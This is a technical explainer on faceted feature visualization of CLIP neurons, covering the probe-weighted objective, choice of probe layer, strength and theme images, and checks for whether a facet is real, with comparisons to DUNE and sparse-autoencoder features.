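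OpenAI presented the resulting images under the headings text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature, with "any" as a seventh option. Goh and colleagues also describe a pose facet. Their theme images came from these datasets:

| Facet | Source of the theme images |
|---|---|
| Architecture, indoor, nature | SUN397, photographs of scenes in 397 categories |
| Pose | VOC2012, everyday photographs with boxes marking the objects |
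| Face | FairFace, with faces balanced by race, gender and age, mixed with Flickr-Faces-HQ, a set of high-quality portraits |

The paper doesn't name a dataset for text or logos, so anyone reproducing those two facets has to choose a collection of images. Its typefaces, colours and backgrounds will affect the visualizations.

Goh and colleagues had trouble getting feature visualization to work at all on the largest CLIP models, for reasons they could not identify, and they concentrated on RN50x4, a mid-sized one. OpenAI released that model's weights, so others can make faceted images of the same neurons.

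### Why the objective includes the gradient

A simpler objective would leave out the gradient and maximize $f(g(x)) + w^T g(x)$. This is a joint objective with the probe in place of the second neuron, and it has the same weaknesses. The image may show a generic face that barely excites the neuron, or a face in one corner and the neuron's preferred object in another, rather than a face that the neuron responds to.

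Multiplying by $\nabla f$ prevents this by giving credit only for theme features that affect the neuron. Take a layer with three activations, and suppose that

$$g = (2,\,1,\,3),\qquad \nabla f = (1,\,0.5,\,0),\qquad w = (-0.5,\,2,\,4)$$

The first activation excites the neuron but is slightly less common in the theme. The second excites the neuron and is common in the theme. The third is the most typical of the theme, but the neuron's response does not currently depend on it. The table shows how much each version of the probe term gains when one activation rises by 1 and $\nabla f$ stays fixed.

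| Activation | Effect on the neuron | Probe weight | Gain without the gradient | Gain with the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Without the gradient, raising the third activation increases the objective most, and that activation already supplies 12 of the 13 points in $w^Tg$. The optimizer would mostly amplify a feature unrelated to the neuron, and the viewer would wrongly conclude that the neuron responds to it. With the gradient, raising the third activation adds nothing, and the second is the only theme feature that still increases the objective.

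Goh and colleagues report that the version with the gradient gave far better images, and they give the same explanation, that the gradient filters out activations irrelevant to the neuron. They also found that the diversity term produced much better images when they computed it from $g\odot\nabla f$ instead of $g$. They judged the images by eye and did not measure the difference. The explanation is still persuasive because the same change helped two quite different terms.

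The filter has a cost, which appears when a route to the neuron is closed. Suppose that the neuron in the example computes

$$f(g) = \operatorname{ReLU}(g_1 + 0.5\,g_2) + \operatorname{ReLU}(g_3 - 2g_1)$$

At $g = (2, 1, 3)$ the second ReLU receives $3 - 4 = -1$ and outputs zero, so the gradient is still $(1, 0.5, 0)$. But the neuron does respond to larger values of the third activation. If $g_3$ rose from 3 to 5, the second ReLU would output 1 and the neuron's response would rise from 2.5 to 3.5. The simpler objective would reveal this because it rewards raising $g_3$ whatever the gradient. The filtered objective doesn't reward raising $g_3$ from this point.

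Mutual inhibition between facets would create this arrangement, so it may be common in the neurons that need faceted images. A run that fails to draw a facet is therefore weak evidence that the neuron lacks it. One can use the simpler objective for the first few dozen steps and then switch to the filtered one, or start from an average of theme images, as Nguyen and colleagues do. Either change may allow the run to reach the facet, and the later steps will then keep the theme features only if the neuron responds to them.

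### A reweighting of what already drives the neuron

For many networks the whole objective has a simpler form. Suppose that everything between $g$ and the neuron consists of weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling, with no constants added anywhere. Multiplying all the activations in $g$ by a positive number $c$ then multiplies the neuron's response by $c$ as well:

$$f(c\,g) = c\,f(g)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and then setting $c = 1$ gives

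$$\sum_i g_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial g_i} = f(g)$$

Each product $g_i\,\partial f/\partial g_i$ is the contribution of activation $i$, and the contributions add up to the neuron's response. Substituting this sum for $f$ in the faceted objective gives

$$f + w^T(g\odot\nabla f) = \sum_i (1+w_i)\,g_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial g_i}$$

The probe therefore changes how much each existing contribution counts, without adding a new goal. In the example, the contributions are 2, 0.5 and 0, which add up to the response of 2.5. The multipliers $1+w_i$ are 0.5, 3 and 5, so the first contribution counts half as much, the second counts three times as much, and the third stays at zero.

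A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the method needs little extra computation. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, $\nabla f$ does not change, and the gradient of the whole objective with respect to $g$ is just $(1+w)\odot\nabla f$. An ordinary visualization already backpropagates from the neuron through this layer to the pixels. To get a faceted image, a program can multiply each entry of the gradient at this layer by $1+w_i$ before continuing to the pixels, without computing the objective's second term.

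Real networks do add constants, called biases. In CLIP's convolutional models they come mainly from batch normalization, which in a trained network multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another. With biases the response becomes

$$f(g) = b + \sum_i g_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial g_i}$$

where $b$ collects all the biases that reach the neuron through ReLUs that are switched on. If the neuron in the first example had a bias of −1, its response would be 1.5, although the contributions still add up to 2.5. The probe reweights the contributions but not $b$.

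This weakens the interpretation of the score more than the steering. The bias $b$ is constant until a ReLU switches, so it doesn't affect an individual step, and multiplying the gradient by $1+w_i$ is still correct. But the contributions no longer add up exactly to the neuron's response, so one can't conclude that a facet supplies, for example, 40 per cent of it. Biases also help determine which ReLUs are on, and therefore which contributions can be reweighted. As activations grow, biases become smaller relative to the contributions. With activations ten times larger, the contributions would add up to 25 and the response would be 24.

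The identity fails completely in other designs. Many vision transformers rescale a layer's activations to a standard size before using them. A neuron that receives $g$ only through such a step responds equally to $g$ and $2g$, so by the same differentiation its contributions add up to zero (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The faceted objective can still be computed, but it is not a reweighting of the response. CLIP's convolutional models also include a transformer-style attention step, but Bocini describes it as coming after the block with the 2,560 channels, so it doesn't affect those channels' visualizations.

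ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the code that OpenAI released with the work. It is a small Python repository of 7.81 kilobytes for reproducing "some of the diagrams", and its last update came on 21 March 2021, 17 days after the article. Somebody who adapts it to another network should check whether the program holds $\nabla f$ constant within each step or also differentiates through it. In a ReLU network the two give the same step. In a network with smooth activation functions they don't, because $\nabla f$ then changes continuously with the image.

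### Choosing the probe layer

Goh and colleagues trained their probe on the lower layers of the model. The probe can't read the neuron's own layer because $\nabla f$ there is zero for every channel except the neuron itself, so the reweighted objective reduces to $(1+w_k)$ times the neuron's response. Every theme then has the same best image as the ordinary objective, unless $w_k$ is below −1, in which case gradient ascent suppresses the neuron.

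If $g$ is the layer directly below the neuron, and the neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations in $g$ with weights $W_i$, then $\partial f/\partial g_i = W_i$, and the faceted objective is the ordinary objective of a neuron whose incoming weights are $(1+w_i)W_i$. The faceted image therefore accurately depicts a slightly edited version of the neuron. This is a useful way to think about the method in general, although with more layers between $g$ and the neuron, the correspondence holds only until a ReLU switches on or off.

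A layer far below the neuron has the opposite problem. Channels near the input detect edges and colours, so a face probe there can distinguish faces from other photographs only by features such as skin tones and smooth shading. The image may take on those colours without containing a face. The middle layers are the natural place to start because they detect parts of objects but don't yet merge the different forms of a concept. No rule gives the best layer in advance, but making the same image with probes at two or three layers shows how much the choice affects the result.

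In a residual network such as CLIP's, the layer must also carry everything that reaches the neuron. These networks add each block's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layers inside the block. If the split falls inside a block, the neuron also receives activations that are not in $g$, which the probe does not influence. Splitting after the addition at the end of a block avoids this.

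The probe can have one weight for each channel or a separate weight for each channel at each position. On an 18 by 18 grid, separate weights mean learning 324 times as many numbers, and they make the probe sensitive to layout. In a collection of portraits, the face is nearly always in the middle, so the probe would reward eyes only in the upper centre of the image. This can help to produce one coherent face instead of scattered eyes and mouths, but it conflicts with the random shifts used to reduce noise in the image. With one weight per channel, the theme features can appear anywhere, and the person making the image has fewer choices to justify.

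### Choosing the probe strength

The formula of Goh and colleagues has no separate setting for the strength of the steering, but the size of $w$ has the same effect. A classifier's decision doesn't change when one multiplies all its weights and its threshold by ten, whereas the multipliers $1+w_i$ change a great deal. The size of $w$ also depends heavily on how one trains the probe. When a linear probe can separate the two sets of images perfectly, the weights of a logistic regression keep growing for as long as training continues, unless a penalty holds them back. It is therefore better to rescale $w$ to a standard length and to add an explicit strength $\lambda$:

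$$f + \lambda\,w^T(g\odot\nabla f)$$

The scale of each channel's values also affects the steering. Suppose two channels are equally informative about the theme, but one varies by about 100 and the other by about 1. The probe will give them weights of roughly 0.01 and 1, so their multipliers at $\lambda = 1$ are 1.01 and 2. The steering would barely amplify the first channel because its values are large. Multiplying each weight by its channel's standard deviation, before rescaling the whole list, makes the two multipliers equal.

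For the example with three activations, the next table shows the gain in the whole objective from raising each activation by 1.

| Strength $\lambda$ | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 4.5 | 0 |

At a strength of 2, the first activation, which excites the neuron most, no longer affects the objective. At 4, the optimizer lowers it. The user may want this, since removing the features of other facets leaves more room for the chosen one. But beyond this point the probe can work directly against the neuron, and the effect can be worse when the gradient and the probe weight are both negative. Suppose an activation inhibits the neuron and the probe associates it with other themes, with $\partial f/\partial g_i = -1$ and $w_i = -2$. At $\lambda = 1$, raising the activation by 1 lowers the neuron's response by 1 and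 makes the image less like the theme. Yet the multiplier is $1 - 2 = -1$, and multiplying it by the gradient of $-1$ gives an increase of 1 in the objective.

The error arises only where a multiplier is negative. Keeping $\lambda$ at or below $1/|w_{\min}|$, where $w_{\min}$ is the most negative weight, prevents it. In the example, this limit is 2. Replacing negative multipliers with zero also prevents the error, and is more practical when a single extreme weight would otherwise force $\lambda$ to be very small.

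*NeuroInspect* (2023), a framework for finding the causes of a classifier's mistakes, faces a related difficulty when it steers a neuron's image toward one output class. Excessive class activation can inhibit the neuron under study, so the objective contains a factor $\gamma$ to prevent this. The framework also rewards CLIP similarity between the image and a written description of the class. A written prompt is a convenient substitute for a collection of theme images, but this similarity term has no filter like $\nabla f$, so the optimizer can raise it by drawing things the neuron doesn't respond to.

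A sensible way to set $\lambda$ is to make a row of images with increasing $\lambda$, starting from zero, and record the neuron's own response $f$ separately from the total, because the total can rise while $f$ falls. Of the images in which the theme is recognizable, the one with the lowest $\lambda$ is the one the probe influences least. If $f$ has already dropped sharply at that setting, the theme is probably a poor match for the neuron.

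### Choosing the theme and contrast images

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of images, which may not be what the user intended. Portraits in Flickr-Faces-HQ are sharp, well lit and centred, so a probe that compares them with ordinary snapshots can do well by detecting sharpness and a blurred background. It would then steer images toward studio photography as much as toward faces. Mixing in a second collection, as Goh and colleagues did with FairFace, makes features specific to one source less useful to the probe. The balance of people in the collection also matters, because many CLIP neurons respond to age, gender or the people of a region. If most of the theme faces belonged to one group, the probe would steer every neuron's face image toward that group's features.

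The contrast images also need to be chosen carefully. Goh and colleagues used generic natural images, which is simple and lets one set serve for all themes, but ordinary photographs often contain people. If a third of the contrast images show faces, the probe has to rely on whatever distinguishes a portrait from a group photograph, so it puts less weight on the face detectors. Removing those photographs gives a cleaner face probe. For scenes, the contrast set determines what the facet represents. A probe trained on indoor photographs against generic ones should give weight to anything typical of interiors, including people sitting at tables. One trained on indoor against outdoor photographs should give more weight to walls, ceilings and lamps.

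Text is the hardest case because images of words resemble each other so closely. Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's activations for pictures of single words. The cosine similarity was about 0.98 for one pair of words, but only 0.52 for nearly the same pair after they subtracted the average over pictures of 10,000 English words. Most of what two such pictures share is therefore the general appearance of black letters on white, and a text probe trained against photographs will mainly learn that appearance. This is partly acceptable, since the neuron is supposed to determine which word appears and the probe only has to favour lettering. But it can also produce pale, high-contrast images with strokes that form no letters. Contrast images with scrambled strokes on the same white background would force the probe to rely on the letters themselves. Printing the theme words in many colours on many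 backgrounds would have a similar effect.

All of this assumes that the user knows which facets to look for. A list of themes such as face, text and nature will miss a facet that nobody thought of, but clustering might find it. One can combine the two approaches by collecting the photographs that excite a neuron most, clustering them as Nguyen and colleagues did, and training a probe to separate each cluster from the others. Because the photographs in the other clusters also excite the neuron, the probe can't succeed by detecting what all the clusters have in common, so its weights describe only how one facet differs from the rest.

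## What faceted images showed in CLIP and how to check a facet

Goh and colleagues got their clearest results with faceted images from CLIP's emotion neurons. CLIP has dozens of these neurons, which respond to facial expressions, body language, drawings and words. The happiness neuron, for example, fires for smiles and the word "joy", and the surprise neuron fires for "OMG!" and even for mostly hidden faces. With the face probe, the optimized images showed expressions that suited each emotion, such as smiling, crying or wide-eyed shock.

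All of these neurons share one face probe, so the probe can explain why each image contains a face, but not why one face smiles and another cries. That difference must come from the neurons or the random starting noise, and a few repeated runs per neuron would rule out the noise.

Region neurons have more facets than emotion neurons. They respond to the names of countries and cities, to local architecture, clothing, wildlife and scripts, to well-known people from the region, and to faces of its most common ethnicity, so probes for nearly every theme can reveal something they respond to. Person neurons respond to a narrower range of things. The Donald Trump neuron fires for photographs, caricatures and effigies of him and for his slogans on hats, so a face or text probe can reveal a lot about it, but a nature probe can reveal very little.

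One early visualization of a South Africa neuron contained the word "Imbewu". The researchers didn't know the word and only later learned that it is the name of a South African television drama, so their expectations could not have led them to see it. An unexpected detail that proves correct is better evidence about a neuron than a smile in the visualization of one already labelled "happiness".

Goh and colleagues chose their published examples by hand, showing whichever image, ordinary or faceted, best illustrated each neuron. Their sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer gives a better idea of how typical such neurons are. They judged 76 per cent of the sample interpretable and 18 per cent polysemantic, and could not yet interpret the other 3 neurons (6 per cent). Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, running from 64 to 88 per cent for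 the interpretable share and from about 7 to 29 per cent for the polysemantic share.

To study this layer, they used optimized images, the photographs that excited each neuron most, and the English words that excited it most when printed as images. The photographs and words make the labels more trustworthy, but they also mean that we can learn little from the 76 per cent figure about how often a faceted image would be right by itself. On the largest CLIP models, where visualization worked poorly, the labels would have to depend mostly on the photographs and words.

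### One shared cue or two separate responses

Two convincing facets don't prove that a neuron has two separate responses. A cat's eyes and a car's headlights are both pairs of bright round spots, so a detector for such pairs would fire for both cats and cars. Unit 55 of mixed4e, the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars, might be such a detector.

Goh and colleagues rejected the idea that the unit detects only bright pairs, such as eyes and lights, because the optimized images also showed a coherent cat head with whiskers, and the chrome and corners of a car. Whiskers and chrome would not activate a detector of bright pairs, so nothing would have pushed the image toward them. Olah and colleagues also point to furry legs, which have nothing resembling a headlight. The unit therefore seems to compute something like "cat or car".

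The images of this unit in *Feature Visualization* were made with the diversity term, which can add stray eyes, so eyes alone would be weak evidence that the unit responds to cats. Whiskers and chrome are stronger evidence, and the photographs that excite the unit are consistent with them. The diversity term can also provide evidence against polysemanticity. *Curve Detectors*, an article on a family of InceptionV1 neurons that respond to curved lines, reports that images of those neurons still contained only curves when the term rewarded differences.

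A measure from neuroscience can make this comparison less dependent on what a viewer notices. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, wanted to know why some neurons in the macaque brain that prefer bodies also fire for certain objects. They modelled each neuron as a weighted sum of an image network's activations and compared the contributions behind two responses. If $g(x)$ holds the activations for image $x$ and $W$ the neuron's incoming weights, the contributions are $c(x) = W\odot g(x)$, and the similarity of two images for that neuron is

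$$s(x_1,x_2) = \frac{c(x_1)\cdot c(x_2)}{\lVert c(x_1)\rVert\,\lVert c(x_2)\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the same activations drive the neuron in both images. For the body neurons, Lappe and colleagues found that the relevant object parts resembled parts of a macaque's body, so a shared cue explained at least some of those responses.

The same calculation would work for a cat and a car. In an invented example, a neuron receives input from three channels that detect bright circles, whiskers and chrome. If the cat's contributions are (3, 4, 0) and the car's are (3, 0, 4), the similarity is 9/25, or 0.36, and the neuron responds to the two largely through different channels. If the contributions are (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1), the similarity is 25/26, or 0.96, and the neuron is mostly a detector of bright circles. Two photographs of different cats give a sensible baseline. But a high similarity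 is not conclusive, because one of the earlier channels may respond to both cats and cars. In that case one has to repeat the comparison one layer earlier.

Some CLIP neurons fall between these two cases. Goh and colleagues describe one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another for actors and velociraptors. They call such neurons conjoined. The concepts overlap superficially in one facet, which is spelling for the first neuron, and differ in the others. Pictures of the words "Philadelphia" and "Philippines" may excite that neuron through the letters they share, while photographs of the city and the islands share no obvious cue.

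A single similarity score would hide this, so computing one within each facet is more informative. High similarity for the printed words and low similarity for the photographs would indicate a conjoined neuron. Goh and colleagues suggest that the overlap may be left over from early training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart, or that it may help to pack more concepts into the layer. They have not ruled out coincidence, which is a serious possibility because a neuron with several facets offers many chances for two unrelated concepts to resemble each other in at least one of them.

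### How a probe can draw a face the neuron ignores

Olah and colleagues treat an ordinary visualization as causal evidence because everything in the image is there to make the neuron fire more. In a faceted image, the probe also rewards content. Multiplying by the gradient $\nabla f$ removes activations that have no effect on the neuron, but a trained network has few weights of exactly zero, so most activations have some small effect and remain.

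A channel for eyes might slightly excite a neuron that detects brick walls, with a gradient of 0.01. If the face probe gives that channel a multiplier $1+\lambda w_i$ of 100, raising the channel by 1 adds 1 to the faceted objective but only 0.01 to the neuron's response. Raising a channel that has a gradient of 1 and a multiplier of 1 would add just as much to the objective. The optimized image may well contain eyes among the bricks, and because people recognize faces from very little, a viewer may conclude that the neuron has a face facet.

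An unbalanced collection of theme images can bias scenes as well as faces. If most of the buildings in a scene collection are from one part of the world, the architecture images of all region neurons will lean toward that region's style. Such a bias is especially hard to detect in CLIP, which has biases of its own. OpenAI reports a "Middle East" neuron (number 1895) associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron (395) that responds to Latin America. A stereotyped face in the image of a region neuron could therefore come from either CLIP or the probe.

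Training two probes on different collections helps separate these sources. For example, one probe could use only FairFace and the other only Flickr-Faces-HQ. Features that appear with only one probe probably come from its photographs. Features that appear with both may still reflect a bias the collections share, and for those the neuron's response to real photographs is the better guide.

### Checks on a single facet

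The easiest check is to compute $f$, the neuron's own objective, on the finished image, without the random shifts or the probe term, and compare the score with those of the neuron's ordinary visualization and an image optimized for the face probe alone. If the faceted image scores far below the ordinary visualization and no better than the probe-only image, the neuron has contributed little to it.

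A high score doesn't show that the neuron responds to the face, because the bricks around the face could be producing the whole score. Covering the face with a blurred patch and measuring again shows whether the face contributes. Another option is to set the probe strength to zero and continue the ascent for about a hundred steps. If the neuron doesn't respond to the face, bricks will probably replace it.

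The next check is to run the same probe on unrelated neurons, perhaps twenty chosen at random, with several starting images each. If neurons for fruit, fonts and brick walls all produce much the same face, the face comes from the probe. Another check is to measure every neuron's response to every image. The happiness neuron should respond more strongly to its own smiling face than to the crying face made for another neuron. Somebody who hasn't seen the neurons' labels can then try to match the images to the photographs that activate each neuron most. The emotion images pass an informal version of this check, since the expressions differ, but Goh and colleagues do not describe a blind comparison.

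The third check replaces the face probe with shuffled versions, made by putting the channels on a common scale and then randomly reassigning the probe's weights among them. The multipliers keep the same sizes but no longer favour faces. Strong reweighting of any kind tends to lower $f$, so about ten shuffled probes show how large a drop to expect from steering in general. If the face probe lowers $f$ much less than the shuffled probes do, the neuron's inputs suit faces better than they suit an arbitrary theme.

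Shuffling may combine channels that never fire together in any image, which makes a real theme look easy by comparison. A probe for an unrelated theme is a harder test. So is a probe trained to separate two random halves of the generic photographs, because it still reflects which channels tend to fire together.

The row of images with increasing strength $\lambda$, which is useful for choosing a setting, is also a fourth check. A recognizable face should appear while $f$ is still close to its starting value if the neuron has a real face facet, but only after $f$ has dropped for the brick neuron. Negative strengths are also worth trying because they show what the neuron responds to when the face features count for less.

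The last and most decisive check is to measure the neuron's response to real images of the facet that were not used to train the probe. These should include the particular kind of face in the optimized image, other faces, and photographs without faces. Goh and colleagues did something similar for the Trump neuron. They searched for photographs of eleven people "giving a speech at a microphone", which kept the setting roughly constant, and compared the neuron's median responses. They also labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90 per cent of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump.

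A check should cover moderate activations as well as the highest ones. For a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", the researchers labelled more than 400 images without knowing how strongly each had activated it. The strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols, whereas the much more common moderate responses were mostly to images related to ethnicity. Optimization maximizes the neuron's activation, so the resulting image may show what causes the rare strong responses and miss what the neuron responds to most of the time.

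Printed words allow a more controlled test than photographs. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) describes one that uses the Stroop dataset, in which colour words appear in coloured letters on coloured backgrounds. The method sorts CLIP's neurons into four types: those that respond to any word, those that respond to one colour word, those that respond to one colour whether it appears as a word, a font colour or a background, and those that barely respond. A neuron that responds to any word could give a very convincing text facet, and only a comparison with other words would show that the particular word in the image doesn't matter.

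Another way to check a facet is to edit real photographs. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) tested neurons of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, by replacing the patch of a photograph that had most excited a neuron. A new patch from one of the neuron's own clusters of top images raised its activation significantly more than random patches or patches in shuffled positions did. Pasting faces into photographs would test a face facet in the same way.

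Goh and colleagues tested how the whole model responds to text by adding it to photographs. When they printed "trash" over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, covering about 8 per cent of the pixels, a classifier built on CLIP labelled 95.4 per cent of them "waste container". With dollar signs, it chose "piggy bank" 36.4 per cent of the time. They had found both attacks by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. The results show that text in a photograph can change how CLIP classifies it, but they can't confirm any single neuron's text facet because the added text affects many neurons at once.

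The checks can disagree, and how they disagree is useful. The numbers in this table are invented. Each is a percentage of the neuron's activation on its ordinary visualization, and "such faces" means photographs that resemble the face in the optimized image.

| Neuron | $f$ with face probe | $f$ with shuffled probes | Photographs of such faces | Photographs without faces | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
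| A | 85 | 45 | 14 | 1 | A real face facet |
| B | 35 | 45 | 1 | 1 | The probe drew the face |
| C | 80 | 78 | 1 | 1 | The face sits beside what the neuron detects |
| D | 40 | 45 | 12 | 1 | A real facet that the optimization missed |

Neuron C would pass a check that used only its activation under the face probe. But its activation stays high under any probe, which suggests that the steering was too weak to change much, and it does not respond to photographs of faces. Neuron D does respond to faces, but it would fail a check that used only the optimized images. The run may have started where the gradient to the face features was zero, so another starting image might recover them.

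### Other ways to separate a neuron's facets

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 look for facets without a list of themes. DUNE (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), which divides one neuron into several subunits, is mathematically the closest to a faceted objective. It collects the image positions where the neuron fires most and computes the contributions $W\odot g$ from the layer directly below. A faceted objective reweights these same contributions when its probe reads that layer. DUNE has no probe and instead clusters the contributions with an algorithm that determines the number of clusters automatically. It then assigns each incoming weight to the subunit where that weight clearly matters most, or shares the weight among subunits if there is no clear winner.

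For the invented cat and car neuron with contributions (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4), a cat subunit would get the whiskers, a car subunit would get the chrome, and each would get half of the bright circles. A cat photograph would then give the cat subunit 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 and the car subunit 1.5. Their sum is 7, the neuron's original response. DUNE leaves the network's output unchanged, whereas a faceted image changes how much each input counts.

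Bağcı and colleagues ran their main tests on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. In one configuration, DUNE divided 673 of a layer's 768 neurons. In the main comparison, the subunits scored 64.9 for the similarity of their top images, up from 36.2 for the original neurons. Dividing the weights at random did substantially worse, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more units. The share of divided neurons is much higher than the 18 per cent that Goh and colleagues judged polysemantic, but the models differ, and a clustering algorithm may split facets that a person would group under one concept.

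Each subunit has its own weights, so one can visualize it in the ordinary way, without a probe that could add something to the image. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes an earlier method with the same advantage, though Bağcı and colleagues note that it needs labelled concepts and leaves an uninterpretable residual neuron. In CLIP's residual networks, DUNE would split only the signal that reaches a neuron through its weights, not the signal that bypasses the block.

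Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied RN50x16, a larger CLIP model than RN50x4. They split each neuron's contribution among the 48 attention heads that combine the image positions after the last convolutional layer. Each head weights the positions and transforms the neurons' values differently. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies in general, but the images for which it contributes most through head 21 show butterflies on clothing. Bu and Gandelsman looked for such sub-concepts in six randomly selected neurons, inspecting candidates that ChatGPT proposed, and found several in each neuron.

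Separating neurons by head would not necessarily recover the facets of a faceted image. A spider neuron's responses to photographs and to printed words could pass through the same heads, and this method would then not separate them. The method does show that later parts of the network use one neuron in different ways, which optimizing the neuron's activation can't show. Many of the neuron-head pairs still respond to unrelated things. The automatic text labels are also coarser than the images. For example, the label for the butterfly clothing pair contains no word for clothing.

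Other methods cluster the images instead of the network's connections. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) groups the patches that most excite a neuron before naming each group, and chooses the number of groups using a score for how compact and well separated they are. That score is undefined for a single group, so without an additional rule such a method finds at least two facets in every neuron. Gupta and Kumar tried to correct for chance by comparing their clusters with randomly rotated copies of the data. Rotation preserves the distances between points, so the copies are exactly as clustered as the original, and this part of their index can't show that the facets are real. Their patch replacements are much better evidence that the facets are real.

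*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) separates units of CLIP's vision transformers that respond to printed text from units that respond to objects. The images that most excite a text unit have little in common except that they contain text, and gradient maps highlight the letters. An object unit's top images show one kind of thing, such as mallards. The text units resemble the any-word neurons of *Color in Visual-Language Models* and would make good controls for a text probe. A faceted image of a text unit should contain lettering but no consistent word. For the spider neuron, words related to spiders should keep appearing when the starting image changes.

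## Whether to combine neurons or sparse-autoencoder features

A neuron that responds to several things brings all of them into a joint objective. Splitting the neuron, as DUNE does, is one remedy. A more common one is to replace neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the entries of its learned dictionary. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the layer's activation vector, the SAE approximates it as

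$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_m z_m\,\mathbf{d}_m$$

where $\mathbf{d}_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $z_m$ is its activation, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector. For any one image, most of the $z_m$ are zero.

The same equation shows what adding two neurons does. Neuron A's activation is one entry of $\mathbf{h}$ and neuron B's is another, so

$$h_A + h_B \approx b_A + b_B + \sum_m (d_{mA} + d_{mB})\,z_m$$

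The sum of two neurons' activations includes every feature that contributes to either one. Suppose neuron A responds to cats with a weight of 1.0 and cars with 0.8, while neuron B responds to bicycles with 1.0 and cars with 0.7. The sum gives cats 1.0, bicycles 1.0 and cars 1.5. If the three are equally easy to produce, the image that maximizes the sum shows a car, and someone who knows the neurons as "cat" and "bicycle" could mistake the car for an interaction between them. Maximizing the sum of the cat and bicycle features avoids this, provided the SAE has separated the features.

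While an SAE feature is active, its activation is a weighted sum of the layer's neurons plus a constant, so the sum of two active features still corresponds to a direction in activation space. But features in many SAEs are harder to optimize than neurons because the SAE keeps only the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero (a TopK SAE). A feature outside the top $K$ gives no gradient, so optimization that starts from noise may never make progress. Maximizing the feature's value before this selection avoids the problem, just as maximizing a neuron's value before the ReLU does.

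### Images made from six units at once

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* compares the two kinds of unit in joint objectives. Its method, TEXTER, explains a classifier's prediction in words. Let $u_j$ be the activation of unit $j$, which may be a neuron or an SAE feature, and let $F_c$ be the classifier's score for class $c$. For a photograph that the classifier assigns to class $c$, the method has four steps:

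1. Score each unit's contribution with integrated gradients. This technique raises all the activations from zero to their actual values in $M = 100$ steps and averages the gradient along the way:

$$s_j = u_j\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial u_j}\Big(\frac{m}{M}\,\mathbf{u}\Big)$$

2. Keep the six units with the highest scores.
3. Run MACO for 512 steps to maximize the plain sum of the six activations.
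4. Convert the classifier's features for the finished image into CLIP's feature space, compare them with about 130 short phrases, and keep the three closest.

For a cat among cushions, an older method that uses the photograph itself returned "cushions", while TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

The phrases are only useful if the optimized image preserves what led to the prediction. The paper tests this on 1,000 ImageNet test photographs, five from each of 200 classes. Images optimized for these photographs were run through the classifier. Top-1 agreement is the share of optimized images that received the photograph's predicted class, and top-5 agreement is the share with that class among the five highest. The confidence ratio is the class's probability on the optimized image divided by its probability on the photograph. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the full lists of class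 scores for the optimized image and the photograph. The DINO networks learned their features from unlabelled images.

| Network | Units | Top-1 | Top-5 | Confidence ratio | Score similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Neurons | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18 | SAE features | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50 | Neurons | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | SAE features | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
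| DINO ResNet-50 | Neurons | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | SAE features | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ViT | Neurons | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| ViT | SAE features | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.44 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | Neurons | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | SAE features | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

In the three convolutional networks, neurons did better than SAE features. For DINO ResNet-50, using an SAE lowered agreement from 0.79 to 0.48, although the paper calls such losses small. In the two vision transformers, SAE features did much better than neurons. With SAE features, the ViT's images nearly always kept the class, but their score similarity was still only 0.44, so they lost much of the remaining pattern of scores.

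### Why the transformers' neurons did so badly

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes a vector for each one. Most such classifiers also compute one extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from all the patches and is used for the final classification. The choice of vector matters for a joint objective because only patch features have a position. One can average a patch feature over the image or measure two of them at the same patch, whereas two class-token features can both be high because of objects at opposite ends of the image.

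The paper's explanation for the low agreement is that transformers mix their features across many neurons, so no six neurons isolate the evidence for a class. This is plausible because the ReLU in a ResNet acts on each channel separately, which gives individual channels a special role that the entries of a transformer's final vector lack.

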